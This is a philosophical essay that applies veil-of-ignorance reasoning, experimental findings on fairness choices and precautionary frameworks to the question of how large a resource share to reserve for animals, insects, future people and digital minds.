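Russow defends Rawls in *Animals in the Original Position*, arguing that this misses the purpose of his theory. Rawls rejected utilitarianism because he thought it failed to respect individuals, and for him respect means protecting their ability to choose and follow their own plans. A calf may prefer one sort of life to another, but that is different from caring about a plan because it is one's own. Russow allows that dolphins or gorillas might qualify. She also accepts that a consistent Rawlsian should leave out humans who never had this ability and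 never will, though other moral duties might still protect them. The 2016 paper *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?* attacks Rowlands's argument more directly, by denying that Rawls was committed to the principle about undeserved advantages.

Russow may well be right about Rawls, but the council doesn't have to follow him. It is dividing resources, and an animal can benefit from land without having a life plan. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* finds no reason in principle to exclude representatives of any sentient being from behind the veil.

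The council must decide who may be behind the veil before it can use the veil to get a number. If the non-bargaining beings are hens and only moral persons may be behind the veil, p is 0 and the council reserves nothing. If every sentient being may be behind it, p is 0.5 and the council reserves at least 20 units. Someone who holds View A, on which only the bargaining parties count, has no reason to include hens.

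### Can anyone imagine being an insect?

For Rowlands, the veil describes a way of reasoning, and being behind it means only that you ignore certain facts about yourself. On this view, the veil can cover animals even though nobody can coherently imagine being a bee. Rowlands agrees that the same person could not have been a dog. But he thinks it makes just as little sense to say that the same person could have had different parents, and people still use the veil to think about justice between humans.

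He distinguishes imagining *that* you lack a characteristic from imagining *what it would be like* to lack it. A man who has no idea what it is like to be a woman can still ask which rules he would want if he were one, provided he knows what women prefer and how the rules would affect them. We can do the same for animals if we know something about their preferences.

This seems a good defence of the veil as a model of impartiality, but it helps less in setting the size of a share. To calculate Harsanyi's average, the chooser must estimate how well off she would be with another being's circumstances and tastes. Harsanyi justified such comparisons by assuming that the same basic psychological laws govern all human preferences, so that anyone with your biology and life history would want what you want. Hens presumably share some of that psychology, bees less of it, and a computer program perhaps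 none. A council could therefore accept that bees belong behind the veil and still have no idea what k is for a bee.

### What if there is nobody there?

Rowlands also imagines God telling him that he might become a rock. He asks whether he would feel anything, and when God says no, he concludes that he needn't make any provision for rocks. Sentience is as undeserved as rationality, but a selfish chooser has no reason to protect herself against an existence in which nothing can matter to her.

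Often we don't know whether a being has experiences. Suppose the chooser has only 20% credence that a being who cannot bargain has any. She then has a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of being a non-bargaining being with experiences, a 0.5 chance of being a bargaining party, and a 0.4 chance of experiencing nothing, in which case the division makes no difference to her. At γ = 1 she divides resources in proportion to the first two chances, so the reserved share is 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%, instead of 50%. For other levels of caution, the credence multiplies the ratio r by 0.2^(1/γ).

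| Risk aversion (γ) | Units reserved if experience is certain | Units reserved at 20% credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 14 |
| 1 | 50 | 17 |
| 2 | 33 | 18 |
| Worst-off rule | 20 | 20 |

Caution now raises the share. A chooser who isn't cautious reserves nothing, just as the council did when it maximised expected choiceworthiness with linear returns. The results also vary much less, with every level of caution from 0.5 upwards giving between 14 and 20 units. If the council has this much doubt about sentience, it matters less that nobody knows the right value of γ.

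The worst-off rule reserves 20 units whether the credence is 100% or 1%, because it depends only on how bad a position could be. Applied strictly, it would also require providing for thermostats if there were any chance that they had feelings. Harsanyi's complaint about the plane to Chicago applies here too, and it seems more serious because there is no clear limit to the things that might conceivably be sentient.

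The 17% also depends on allowing the chooser to turn out to be nobody. Suppose instead that she must be someone, and that the non-bargaining beings are either all sentient or all not. If they are not, she will certainly be a bargaining party. Her overall chance of being a sentient non-bargaining being is still 0.1, but her chance of being a bargaining party rises to 0.9, so at γ = 1 she reserves 10 units. Both versions are impartial between the beings who have experiences, so it is hard to see what could settle which is right.

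The council's original 20% was its credence in View B, a moral view, and the veil does not handle moral doubt in the same way. Someone who holds View A may agree that hens suffer but deny that their suffering gives them a claim. Yet a selfish chooser who might be a suffering hen will care about the suffering, whatever View A implies. The council would have to account for its moral doubt outside the veil, for instance by reserving a fifth of the amount chosen behind it. At γ = 1 that would also be 10 units.

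### Counting insects

The council case conveniently has equal numbers on each side. With eight billion humans and 25 billion farmed chickens, p is 0.76. Adding the common guess of 10¹⁹ insects raises p to 0.9999999992. At γ = 1 the reserved share equals p, so all of humanity would have to live on less than a ten-millionth of one unit, and each ant would be entitled to as much as each person.

The worst-off rule leaves more for humans if insects need few resources to be well off. If a unit of resources produced 1.25 billion times as much welfare for an insect as for a human, the two groups would get half each. But this assumes that an insect could be as well off as a person. If an insect's best possible life has only a tiny fraction of the welfare of an ordinary human life, insects will always be the worst off, and the rule gives them priority for as long as anything can still improve their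 lives.

The chance of being an insect also depends on whether the chooser counts all lives or only the creatures alive at one time. If insects live for a month on average and humans for 80 years, one human life spans about 960 generations of insects. Counting all lives would therefore make the ratio of insects to humans nearly a thousand times as high. Harsanyi had little reason to address this, because he was writing about people, whose lives are roughly similar in length.

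A council could keep the number of insects from pushing p close to 1 by supposing that the chooser first draws a kind of being and then a member of that kind. If humans and insects were the two kinds, p would go back to 0.5. But if each of the million or so named species of insect were a separate kind, p would be almost 1 again.

### Future people and just savings

Harsanyi points out that Rawls's worst-off rule would require no saving for future people if technology continues to improve. Later generations would then be richer than the present one even if it saved nothing for them, so saving would take from the poorer generation to give to the richer.

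In the council case, suppose the non-bargaining beings are future people whose inherited technology will give them a welfare of 100 before any units are reserved. Reserving x units then leaves the bargaining parties with a welfare of 100 − x and the future people with 100 + 4x. The worst-off rule now reserves nothing, γ = 2 reserves 17 units, and γ = 1 reserves 38. Harsanyi's average still gives the future people everything, because a unit does more good for them than for the bargaining parties, however rich the future people are.

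Rawls dealt with this by adding a just savings principle, under which each generation saves at the rate it could rationally expect earlier generations to have saved for it. In the first edition of his book, he suggested that the choosers might be heads of families who care about their nearest descendants. Harsanyi called this ad hoc because Rawls otherwise assumes that the choosers are indifferent to one another's interests. In the revised edition, Rawls instead had the choosers assume that all previous generations had followed the principle they were choosing. The choosers don't know which generation they belong to, so any who vote for a low rate risk being born late and inheriting little.

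The revised principle seems fair, but it doesn't specify a savings rate. Utilitarians have tried to calculate one. In 1928 Frank Ramsey showed that under seemingly reasonable assumptions, the best rate could easily be much more than half of national income. Harsanyi found this unacceptable too, and thought Ramsey had overestimated what future people gain from our saving. New technology can make an investment useless, as railways did to newly built canals. People also value income partly for the status it gives them, which disappears when everyone's income rises, and inherited wealth can leave people with little motivation to work. These are sensible reasons to save less than Ramsey's figure, but Harsanyi does not say how much less.

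A deeper difficulty is that the choice affects who will exist. Suppose a council of 100 people has 100 units of resources. If it reserves nothing, nobody else will be born, and each member will have a welfare of 1. If it reserves 10 units, 100 more people will be born with a welfare of 0.4 each, and each member will have 0.9. Reserving the 10 units lowers average welfare from 1 to 0.65, so a chooser who is certain to exist and maximises the average will reserve nothing.

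A chooser who might be any of the 200 possible people, including those never born, would instead prefer the second policy. If not existing counts as zero, her expected welfare is 0.5 under the first policy and 0.65 under the second. Both answers have unpleasant implications. The first chooser would approve of preventing the birth of anyone whose life would be good but below average. The second would accept an enormous population with lives barely worth living if the total were high enough. We can't use the veil to decide between them, because the n in Harsanyi's 1/n must be fixed before the choice begins.

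### Copying digital minds

With digital minds, somebody can change n deliberately. Suppose the council's non-bargaining beings are digital and their owner makes nine copies of each, raising p from 0.5 to 0.91. If k remains 4, the reserved share rises from 50 to 91 units at γ = 1, and from 20 to 71 under the worst-off rule.

If each copy needs only a tenth as much as the originals did to live equally well, k rises to 40. The share under the worst-off rule then falls back to 20 units, because making the larger population as well off as the council takes no more resources than before. At γ = 1 the share stays at 91 units, because that chooser gives every being the same resources however little it needs.

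An owner who expects to manage the reserved resources on the minds' behalf therefore has a motive to copy them before the council counts them, and the council has a motive to delete some. Fixing p at an earlier date would remove both motives. Later copies would then have to live on what the council had reserved for the originals, which is harsh because, like children, they did not choose when they were created.

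The veil gives some reason to count identical copies running in sync as one position, because a chooser would have the same experiences whichever copy they turned out to be. But an owner could then turn a thousand copies into a thousand positions by giving each a slightly different memory.

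## What do people choose in veil-of-ignorance experiments?

The share someone would choose behind a veil depends heavily on how cautious they are, and philosophers disagree about how cautious they ought to be. Experimenters have asked people to choose before they learn their own positions, often with money at stake. Most of the groups they studied wanted to guarantee everyone a minimum, but differed widely on how high it should be.

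### Most groups chose a guaranteed minimum

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In most of them, the group had to agree on a principle for distributing income before its members knew who would get what. The students could propose their own principle or choose one of four:

- the highest possible income for the poorest person, which is close to Rawls's rule
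- the highest average income, which is close to Harsanyi's
- the highest average income, provided nobody fell below a minimum that the group specified
- the highest average income, provided the gap between richest and poorest stayed within a limit that the group specified.

In the basic version, students first practised alone. Each chose a principle, then drew a slip from a bag showing their income class and what they would have earned under the other principles. The experimenters paid $1 for every $10,000 of imaginary household income. On one sample slip, a student in the lowest class would have earned $0.60 under the highest-average principle, $1.20 with a $12,000 minimum and $1.30 under Rawls's rule.

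The five students then discussed the principles, typically for about 25 minutes, and usually had to agree unanimously by secret ballot. If they could not agree, the experimenters picked an income distribution at random. Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 63 chose the guaranteed minimum, 10 the highest average, 7 the limited gap and 1 Rawls's rule.

Discussion seems to have increased support for the guaranteed minimum, which 57% of students ranked first at the start and 70% ranked first after the group decision. In a separate set of experiments, the experimenters announced a minimum of $9,900 without any discussion, and the proportion who ranked that principle first stayed at half. Although 76 groups reached a unanimous decision, every member personally preferred the chosen principle in only 20 of them. One group chose the highest average after a member insisted on judging like a god looking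 down on society, while another student said he hoped he wouldn't end up at the bottom.

### How the groups settled the level

Sixty-one groups set their minimum as a dollar figure. The figures ranged from $2,000 to $24,000, with a median of $12,000, and about half were between $10,000 and $13,000. Eleven groups chose exactly $10,000 and nine chose exactly $12,000.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer think the groups reached these figures by bargaining. Students wanted to protect people who couldn't earn enough, but they also worried about taking money from people who had worked for it and about leaving the poor with little reason to work. Group members' general attitudes to redistribution, measured by a questionnaire, explained about 44% of the variation in the minimum. Adding the location of the experiment raised this to 57%. The average minimum was $19,733 in Poland and about $10,900 in North America.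 Students' social backgrounds and attitudes to risk explained little.

Behind the veil, personal politics therefore had less influence on the choice of principle than on the choice of number. This is awkward for a council that wants to use the veil to choose a number, because members who already favoured redistribution would probably argue for a larger guarantee even if they had no idea which positions they would occupy.

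Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that a fair minimum depends on circumstances, and would be lower in China than in the United States. That is reasonable when national incomes differ, but it doesn't explain why two American groups facing the same task chose such different figures.

Changes to the experiment's design had no detectable effect on the minimum that groups set. It was similar when the experimenters removed every mention of justice from the instructions, and when they gave each student a $40 credit and had the group decide how to distribute losses from it. But each comparison had only three to seven groups per version, so it could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

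### From a minimum income to a reserved share

In the practice problem, the average of the five income classes was around $20,000, so a $12,000 minimum would guarantee each person about 60% of the average income. This conversion is rough because the groups set their minimums without knowing which distributions were available.

The council could apply the same principle by guaranteeing every being 60% of an equal portion. An equal division gives each side 50 units, so each side would first get 30. The other 40 would go wherever they produced the most welfare. The non-bargaining beings would get all 40 if a unit does four times as much for them as for the bargaining parties (k = 4), while the bargaining parties would keep all 40 if it does only a quarter as much for the non-bargaining beings (k = ¼).

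| Minimum | Fraction of $20,000 | Units reserved, k = 4 | Units reserved, k = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (lowest) | 10% | 95 | 5 |
| $10,000 (most common) | 50% | 75 | 25 |
| $12,000 (median) | 60% | 70 | 30 |
| $19,733 (Polish average) | 99% | 51 | 49 |

When k is 4, maximizing the average without a minimum would give everything to those who cannot bargain. The minimum then protects the bargaining parties, so raising it reduces the reserved share.

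The median minimum gives the same shares as a risk aversion of about 0.6 in the earlier formula. The students were therefore much less cautious than Rawls expected and somewhat more cautious than Harsanyi expected.

A guaranteed minimum also limits how much a large population can claim. If k is below 1, anything left over goes to humans. With eight billion humans and 25 billion chickens, a 60% guarantee would reserve about 45 units for the chickens. Adding ten quintillion insects would raise the total reserved for animals only to about 60 units, whereas an equal division would leave humans almost nothing.

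### The greater total or the worst-off?

Later experiments seem to disagree about how the veil changes people's choices. Huang, Greene and Bazerman's *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019) reports seven experiments with over 6,000 participants, in which the veil made people more likely to choose the greater total benefit.

In one of the dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth person into its path. Participants in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would selfishly want. Pushing gave them a five-in-six chance of survival. They then judged the version without the veil as outsiders, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had seen only that version.

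The same approach affected a real donation. Participants could give $200 to a charity in India or to one that could cure one American of blindness. According to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), those in the veil group first imagined a two-in-three chance of being an Indian the charity helped and a one-in-three chance of being the American. They were more likely than other participants to choose the Indian charity.

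Huang and colleagues also tested whether just thinking about probabilities would have the same effect as the veil. In a dilemma about a self-driving car, the comparison group imagined a nine-in-ten chance of being its only passenger and a one-in-ten chance of being one of nine pedestrians. The veil group, which imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten people, was more willing to sacrifice the passenger to save the pedestrians. So it seems to matter that the imagined chances are equal.

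Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, found by contrast that the veil moved choices towards helping the worst-off. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain for five online studies in which players harvested trees for money. Each participant played with three others, who were really computer programs. Each player had a field, and some fields had far more trees than others. The participant decided whether an AI assistant would help the players with the poorest fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the richest. Some participants knew which field they had, while others chose before finding out.

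In the two largest studies, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high behind the veil as without it. Two smaller studies also found an effect. In the fifth, the experimenters replaced the verbal descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results, and found no significant effect. How a council words its options might therefore affect its choice.

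These results seem to conflict but can be reconciled. In the trolley case, somebody dies under either option, so the worst position is equally bad in both and Rawls's rule gives no reason to prefer either. The obvious remaining difference is the number of deaths. In the harvest game, helping the people with the poorest fields meant collecting fewer trees overall, so participants had to decide whether that help mattered more than the total harvest.

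In a follow-up, *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked participants whether the last ventilator should go to a 65-year-old who arrived first or a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either patient, if saved, would live to 80. Veil reasoning moved participants towards saving the younger patient and reversed older participants' opposition to doing so. The study has a similar limitation, because this result fits both Harsanyi's view and Rawls's. Saving the younger patient adds 55 years of life instead of 15, and it also prevents the worst outcome, which is dying at 25.

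The instructions and comparison groups differed too. Huang and colleagues gave participants exact odds and told them to think selfishly, which encourages people to calculate an average. Their comparison group in the trolley case had no personal stake and was probably reluctant to use a person's body to stop the trolley. In Weidinger and colleagues' experiment, the comparison group knew which principle would earn them more money. The veil could therefore weaken a moral rule in the first experiment and self-interest in the second.

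The council's problem is more like the harvest game, because its resources can be divided and some beings may end up much worse off than others. But a choice between two principles doesn't determine how large the share should be. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing mixed principles next, including ones that combine a guaranteed return for the worst-off with maximisation.

They also tested whether people would stick to their choices. After the round, they assigned each participant a random field and asked which principle the participant would choose in another, hypothetical round. In the second study, some people had benefited from helping the worst-off but would now lose by it. In this group, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. This is encouraging for a council whose members will eventually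 learn that they are giving something up, though no money depended on the second answer.

### Insurance or concern for others?

Someone who chooses an equal distribution behind a veil may be insuring herself against a bad position, or may care about whoever ends up there. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, tried to separate these motives, partly by comparing choices that affected only the chooser with choices that also affected someone else. If people only wanted insurance, they should choose the same way in both cases.

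Participants gave more priority to the worst-off when somebody else was affected, and many wanted more equality than insuring themselves would explain. Only a minority followed Rawls's rule. The evidence that people choose equality out of concern for others is less secure than the evidence that they choose it as insurance. Hörisch's 2007 working paper, *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, reported that both men and women responded to the risk, but only women showed additional concern for equality.

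Weidinger and colleagues argue more strongly that fairness matters. In their first study, mentions of fairness in people's explanations of their decisions accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because participants gave their explanations after choosing. Anyone who had helped the worst-off could describe that choice as fair, even if they had mainly worried about getting a poor field.

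In the fourth study, the experimenters told participants that the other players were bots. The veil still made participants more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off. They had no obvious reason to be concerned for bots, so this looks more like insurance against being worst-off themselves, or a habit of choosing whatever seems fair. Those who had chosen behind the veil were also no longer significantly more likely to stick to their choice when it would cost them money, though the study was small.

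### Nobody in these experiments could turn out to be a hen

No participant in these experiments could turn out to be an animal, a future person or a digital mind. The bots in the harvest game come closest, but participants could only be assigned a better or worse field, not a bot's position, and the bots had nothing to gain.

This makes it hard to apply the results to a reserved share. An experimenter can expose students to a real risk of low pay, but not to a risk of being a hen. A student who only imagines being a hen has nothing to insure herself against, so she would reserve resources for hens only out of concern for them or willingness to follow the thought experiment. People would therefore probably guarantee less to hens than the students guaranteed to each other.

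The students' reasons for setting a particular level don't transfer well either. They kept the minimum down partly because they thought a generous one would discourage people from working, and one student defended having a minimum because poverty leads to crime. Neither reason applies to hens, though the worry about incentives might apply to future people, since a generation that inherits a great deal may work less. The students also had some idea of what $10,000 would buy, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer used that figure as a notional poverty line, but there is no equivalent for shrimp.

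Huang and colleagues' two-stage method could be adapted for animals because it asks people only to imagine the other positions before making a real decision. Participants might imagine having an equal chance of being a farmer or any one of nine hens, then divide real money between a charity for farmers and one for hens. But the experimenter would have to decide how many hens to include and whether each should have the same chance as the farmer. Someone who holds View A, on which only the bargaining parties count, could object to both decisions.

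## How much should be added in case moral status has been underestimated?

Under any of these methods, the council could reserve too small a share because it has underrated the beings who cannot bargain. Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, describes how doctors made this sort of mistake with a patient, Kate Bainbridge. When she was 26, inflammation of her brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed that she was unconscious, so nobody explained why she had a feeding tube. Once she could use a keyboard, she described how frightened she had been and said she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain of suction through her mouth.

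A council that worries it has underestimated moral status can reserve more than its best estimate. The extra amount is called a precautionary margin, and the council adds it because it thinks reserving too little would be worse than reserving too much. If its best estimate is 10 units and it reserves 21, the margin is 11.

### When Birch would take precautions

Birch's *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017) adapts a principle from environmental policy. Under the United Nations' 1992 version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under Birch's version, a lack of full scientific certainty about whether animals are sentient is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect them from serious harm.

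He then proposes a rule about evidence and a rule about action. Together, they would have lawmakers treat a whole order of animals as sentient if sound experiments find at least one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species. Hermit crabs, for example, will put up with electric shocks in a good shell that would drive them out of a poor one, so they seem to weigh pain against the quality of the shell. For Birch, that is enough to justify protecting all roughly 15,000 species of decapod, the order that includes crabs and lobsters. The caution lies in generalizing from one sign in one species to the whole order, not in accepting weaker experiments. He also rejects the more extreme policy of presuming that every animal is sentient until someone proves otherwise, because it is hard to see what research could ever prove that an animal isn't sentient.

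Under the rule about action, lawmakers should bring such animals within the scope of animal protection law and look for the most cost-effective way to prevent the harm, without first asking whether preventing it is worthwhile given their other goals. This gives the council a reason to do something for hens cheaply, but doesn't indicate how much to do. Birch deliberately leaves open how far protection should go. He suggests as a rule of thumb that more sentient animals should get more oversight, but admits he can't say how to measure degrees of sentience. After criticism from other researchers, Birch's *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017) made the rule less demanding, so that a single sign of sentience may sometimes call for urgent research instead of immediate protection.

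A low standard of evidence also does little if the people who would bear the burden of protection can block it. In 2005 an expert panel advised the European Union to protect decapods used in research. Biomedical researchers resisted fiercely, and the 2010 directive left decapods out.

### A panel to decide what is proportionate

In his 2024 book, Birch replaces the single sign with a broader category, the sentience candidate. This is a being for which the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience and is detailed enough for people to design precautions. Adult vertebrates, octopuses, many crustaceans and adult insects qualify. Anyone whose decisions put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering should consider which precautions would be proportionate, meaning enough to address the risk but no more burdensome than necessary.

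Birch would leave that judgement to citizens' panels of about 150 randomly chosen people. Experts would tell the panel what each option was likely to achieve, and the panel would then apply four tests:

- whether the option is permissible in principle, given the society's shared values
- whether it is adequate, so that it reduces the risk to an acceptable level or, failing that, by as much as any permissible option can
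- whether its costs are reasonably necessary to achieve this
- whether it is consistent with how people treat other risks, including any new risk that the option itself creates.

Suppose a panel had to choose between reserving 5, 20 and 50 units. If it thought that 5 was inadequate and that 20 and 50 were both adequate, it would choose 20, because the other 30 units would be unnecessary. Its choice depends almost entirely on what it considers adequate, and Birch refuses to settle that in advance. He thinks a general threshold, such as reducing the probability of harm to 10%, would be arbitrary, and that people don't agree on precise probabilities of sentience. He also doubts that there is an appropriate common scale for harms as different as animal suffering and lost economic growth.

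Birch chooses ordinary citizens because, in his view, ethicists can explain a conflict between values but have no special insight into which value should win. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, reply that almost everything in Birch's framework depends on the standard of proportionality, which he leaves to a committee that will favour humans. They imagine allocating seats by each species' population, multiplied by its probability and degree of sentience. If insects had a 10% chance of being sentient, to a millionth of the human degree, they would get about a hundred seats for every human seat.

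Birch allows panels to co-opt members who speak for affected groups. But the number co-opted would largely determine the share, just as the number of trustees would have in a Nash bargain.

### One chance in a thousand

According to WellBeing International's *The Moral Circle* (2025), a review of the philosopher Jeff Sebo's book of that name, Sebo thinks we should extend moral concern to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, which he defines as roughly one in a thousand. People already take risks of that size seriously in other areas. Few would excuse a drunk driver, for example, because he had only a one in a thousand chance of killing somebody.

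The threshold determines who gets some consideration, not how much they get. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that Sebo describes two ways to decide how much and stays neutral between them. On the expected weight view, we multiply the size of a possible harm by its probability. On the precautionary view, we act as if the harm will happen.

The choice greatly affects the reserved share. Suppose the council had only 0.1% credence in View B, which recommends reserving 50 units. On the expected weight view, it would reserve 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 units. On the precautionary view, it would reserve all 50, but nothing if its credence fell slightly below the threshold. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that Sebo means the precautionary view literally, partly because some possible harms exclude each other. An animal can't both die now and suffer later, so nobody can consistently assume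 both.

Sebo comes closest to proposing a size when he discusses the long run. He suggests that if humans ever become able to devote most of their resources to nonhumans sustainably, they might have a duty to do so. That would mean more than 50 of the council's 100 units. Until then, he thinks humans have a right and a duty to prioritise themselves to some extent, because our species is still at an early stage of development. The council can't easily get a number for today from this, because it would have to know how much it could sustain.

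In 2017, Simon Knutsson and Christian Munthe proposed an approach based on character rather than thresholds. Birch summarises their virtue of precaution as avoiding the reckless or negligent imposition of risks on others. A person with this virtue would notice that a snail might matter and take some care over it, even without a theory of snail sentience. This seems a good description of decent behaviour, and it avoids the sudden jump at one in a thousand. But two equally careful people could reserve very different amounts, such as 5 units and 40.

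### A rule that does give a number

A newsagent deciding how many papers to order faces a simpler version of the council's problem. If an unsold paper costs her 1 and a missed sale costs her 3, she should order more than she expects to sell, but not enough to meet the highest demand she can imagine.

Let Cu be the cost of each unit by which the reserved share is too low, and Co the cost of each unit by which it is too high. Let F be the probability that the right share is no higher than the amount the council has already reserved. If the council reserves one more small unit, there is a probability of 1 − F that the unit was needed, which saves Cu, and a probability of F that it wasn't, which wastes Co. The council should keep adding units until the two balance:

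Cu × (1 − F) = Co × F, and therefore F = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

If underestimates are three times as bad as overestimates, F is 3 ÷ 4, so the council should reserve an amount that is 75% likely to be enough.

To use the rule, the council needs a probability distribution for the right share. Suppose the median is 10 units, the figure the council got by averaging the recommendations of its two moral views. Suppose also that the distribution is lognormal, with a factor of three per standard deviation. The right share is then as likely to be above 30 units as below 3.3, and has about two chances in three of being between them. The share z standard deviations above the median is 10 × 3^z units.

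| Cost ratio (Cu:Co) | Point in the distribution | Units reserved | Units reserved if the odds are lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 3:1 | 75% | 21 | 19 |
| 9:1 | 90% | 41 | 31 |
| 19:1 | 95% | 61 | 40 |
| 99:1 | 99% | 129 | 59 |

At a cost ratio of 99:1, the calculation gives a reserve of 129 units, but the council has only 100. This happens because a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, and this one gives about a 2% chance that the right share is more than 100 units. Any cost ratio above about 54:1 gives a reserve larger than the total.

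There are several ways to repair this, and they give different answers. The council could treat every impossible value as 100, and so give everything away. It could discard the impossible values and rescale the rest, which gives 82 units. Or it could apply the factor of three to the odds, meaning the ratio of reserved to unreserved units, which can rise without limit while the share stays below 100. This method, used in the last column, gives 59 units. The choice of curve hardly matters at a ratio of 3:1, but the more cautious the council is, the more its answer depends on the far end of a curve it chose mainly for convenience.

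The rule also assumes that the tenth unit of error is no worse than the first. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the council should reserve the average of the distribution instead of a chosen percentile. The average of the lognormal curve (before any repair) is 18 units, so the council would add a margin of 8 units even if errors in the two directions were equally bad.

### Where would the cost ratio come from?

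Based on the council's own figures, reserving one unit too few seems to lose three times as much welfare as reserving one too many. If View B is right, a unit that should have been reserved would have produced 4 units of welfare for the other beings but produced only 1 for the bargaining parties, so the loss is 3. If View A is right and only the bargaining parties count, each reserved unit loses 1. With this 3:1 ratio, the council would reserve 21 units.

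This is not yet precaution as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong define it, which requires sometimes being willing to do worse on average to avoid the worst outcomes. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is justified by expected value alone, since the average loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 takes precaution, because the average loss is only 5. They are not sure whether Birch favours precaution in this sense, and think that ordinary expected value would have been enough to justify sedating Bainbridge. *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization* (Ng 2017) defends Birch's earlier principle on expected-value grounds.

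At 9:1, the council would count welfare lost through neglect three times as heavily as welfare lost through generosity. There could be reasons to do this, since many people think it is worse to wrong a helpless being than to make a sacrifice that turns out to be unnecessary. But the council would need to say why it is three times as bad, and moving from 3:1 to 9:1 nearly doubles the reserved share.

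The council also risks counting the same doubt twice. It has 80% credence that the right share is 0 units and 20% that it is 50, rather than a smooth curve of beliefs around 10. Applied directly to those beliefs, the rule reserves nothing at any cost ratio below 4:1 and 50 units at any ratio above it. To justify the smooth curve, the council has to be unsure about something else, such as what its estimate would be after ten more years of research. If it spreads a curve around 10 because it doubts whether animals matter, it has already used that doubt to lower its estimate from 50 to 10.

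Choosing the width of the curve is as hard as choosing the cost ratio. At 9:1, a factor of two per standard deviation would give 24 units, while a factor of ten would give 191. The uncertainty in estimates for real animals varies this much. In Rethink Priorities' figures for welfare ranges, the 95th percentile is 2.6 times the median for chickens and 37 times the median for shrimp. If the right share rose in proportion to the welfare range, a council using a ratio of 19:1 would multiply its best estimates for chickens and shrimp by these factors.

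The largest margins would therefore go to the animals that people know least about. Research that narrowed the uncertainty about shrimp would shrink their share even if the best estimate stayed the same, so anyone who wanted more for shrimp would have a reason to discourage it. Birch's framework, by contrast, tends to encourage such research. When the evidence is too thin to guide precautions, he classes an animal as an investigation priority and recommends studying it before deciding how to protect it.

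### Toxicology's factor of 100

Regulators of food chemicals have used a fixed margin for about seventy years. They take the highest dose that causes no detectable harm in laboratory animals and divide it by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration defended the figure in 1954. They wanted to allow for people being more sensitive than laboratory animals, for some people being more sensitive than others, and for chemicals that might be more harmful in combination. They regarded 100 as a good target, not an exact measure of safety. Toxicologists later explained it as two factors of ten, one for the difference between animals and humans and one for differences among people.

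Data collected since then suggest that ten is about right, though not exact, for both purposes. Small animals process chemicals faster for their weight than large ones do. This alone justifies a factor of about 4 for rats, 7 for mice and 1.4 for dogs, and regulators often multiply by a further 2.5 for other differences between species, which gives 10 for rats, 17.5 for mice and 3.5 for dogs. Studies of how quickly people clear drugs from their bodies found that the usual allowance for human variation covers most healthy adults but can be too small for newborns and people who lack a particular enzyme.

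In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick proposed splitting each of the two tenfold safety factors into two smaller ones, one for how the body handles a chemical and one for how its tissues respond. Regulators can then replace one of the smaller factors if they have good data on a particular chemical. They kept the two tenfold factors as the default, mainly because most chemicals lack such data. A default also saves them from negotiating a new margin with every manufacturer. Since 1996, American law has required another factor of ten to protect children from pesticides, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe.

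Multiplying two margins gives a combined margin that is stricter than either one alone. Suppose each factor of ten is enough in 95% of cases, and the two kinds of variation are independent and lognormal. The product is then enough in about 99% of cases, because extreme values of both are unlikely to occur together. A regulator who applies the cost-ratio rule to each factor with a ratio of 19:1 therefore acts as if the ratio were about 99:1.

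The council could easily do the same by accident if it took cautious figures for the probability of sentience, the capacity for welfare and the number of beings, and then multiplied them. If the figures were at the 95th percentiles of three equally wide lognormal curves, the result would correspond to a cost ratio of about 450:1. Multiplying best estimates and adding one margin at the end would be better, because the council could then see how large the margin is.

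The factor of 100 itself can't be applied to the council's share. Multiplying its 10 units by even one of the two tens would give away everything, whereas dividing a dose by 100 always leaves some dose. A food company that has to use less of one colouring can usually find another, but the bargaining parties have no substitute for land or computing power in general.

Toxicologists can also check some of their margins against what happens to people, because doctors may eventually see the illness that a lax limit causes. But no method now available would show, even after thirty years, that the council's allowance for shrimp was four times too small.

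### Precaution in the other direction

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because there are risks on every side. A regulator who keeps a new medicine off the market until its safety is certain protects patients from side effects, but some of those patients may die of the disease it would have treated. If the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, it forbids both approving the medicine and withholding it.

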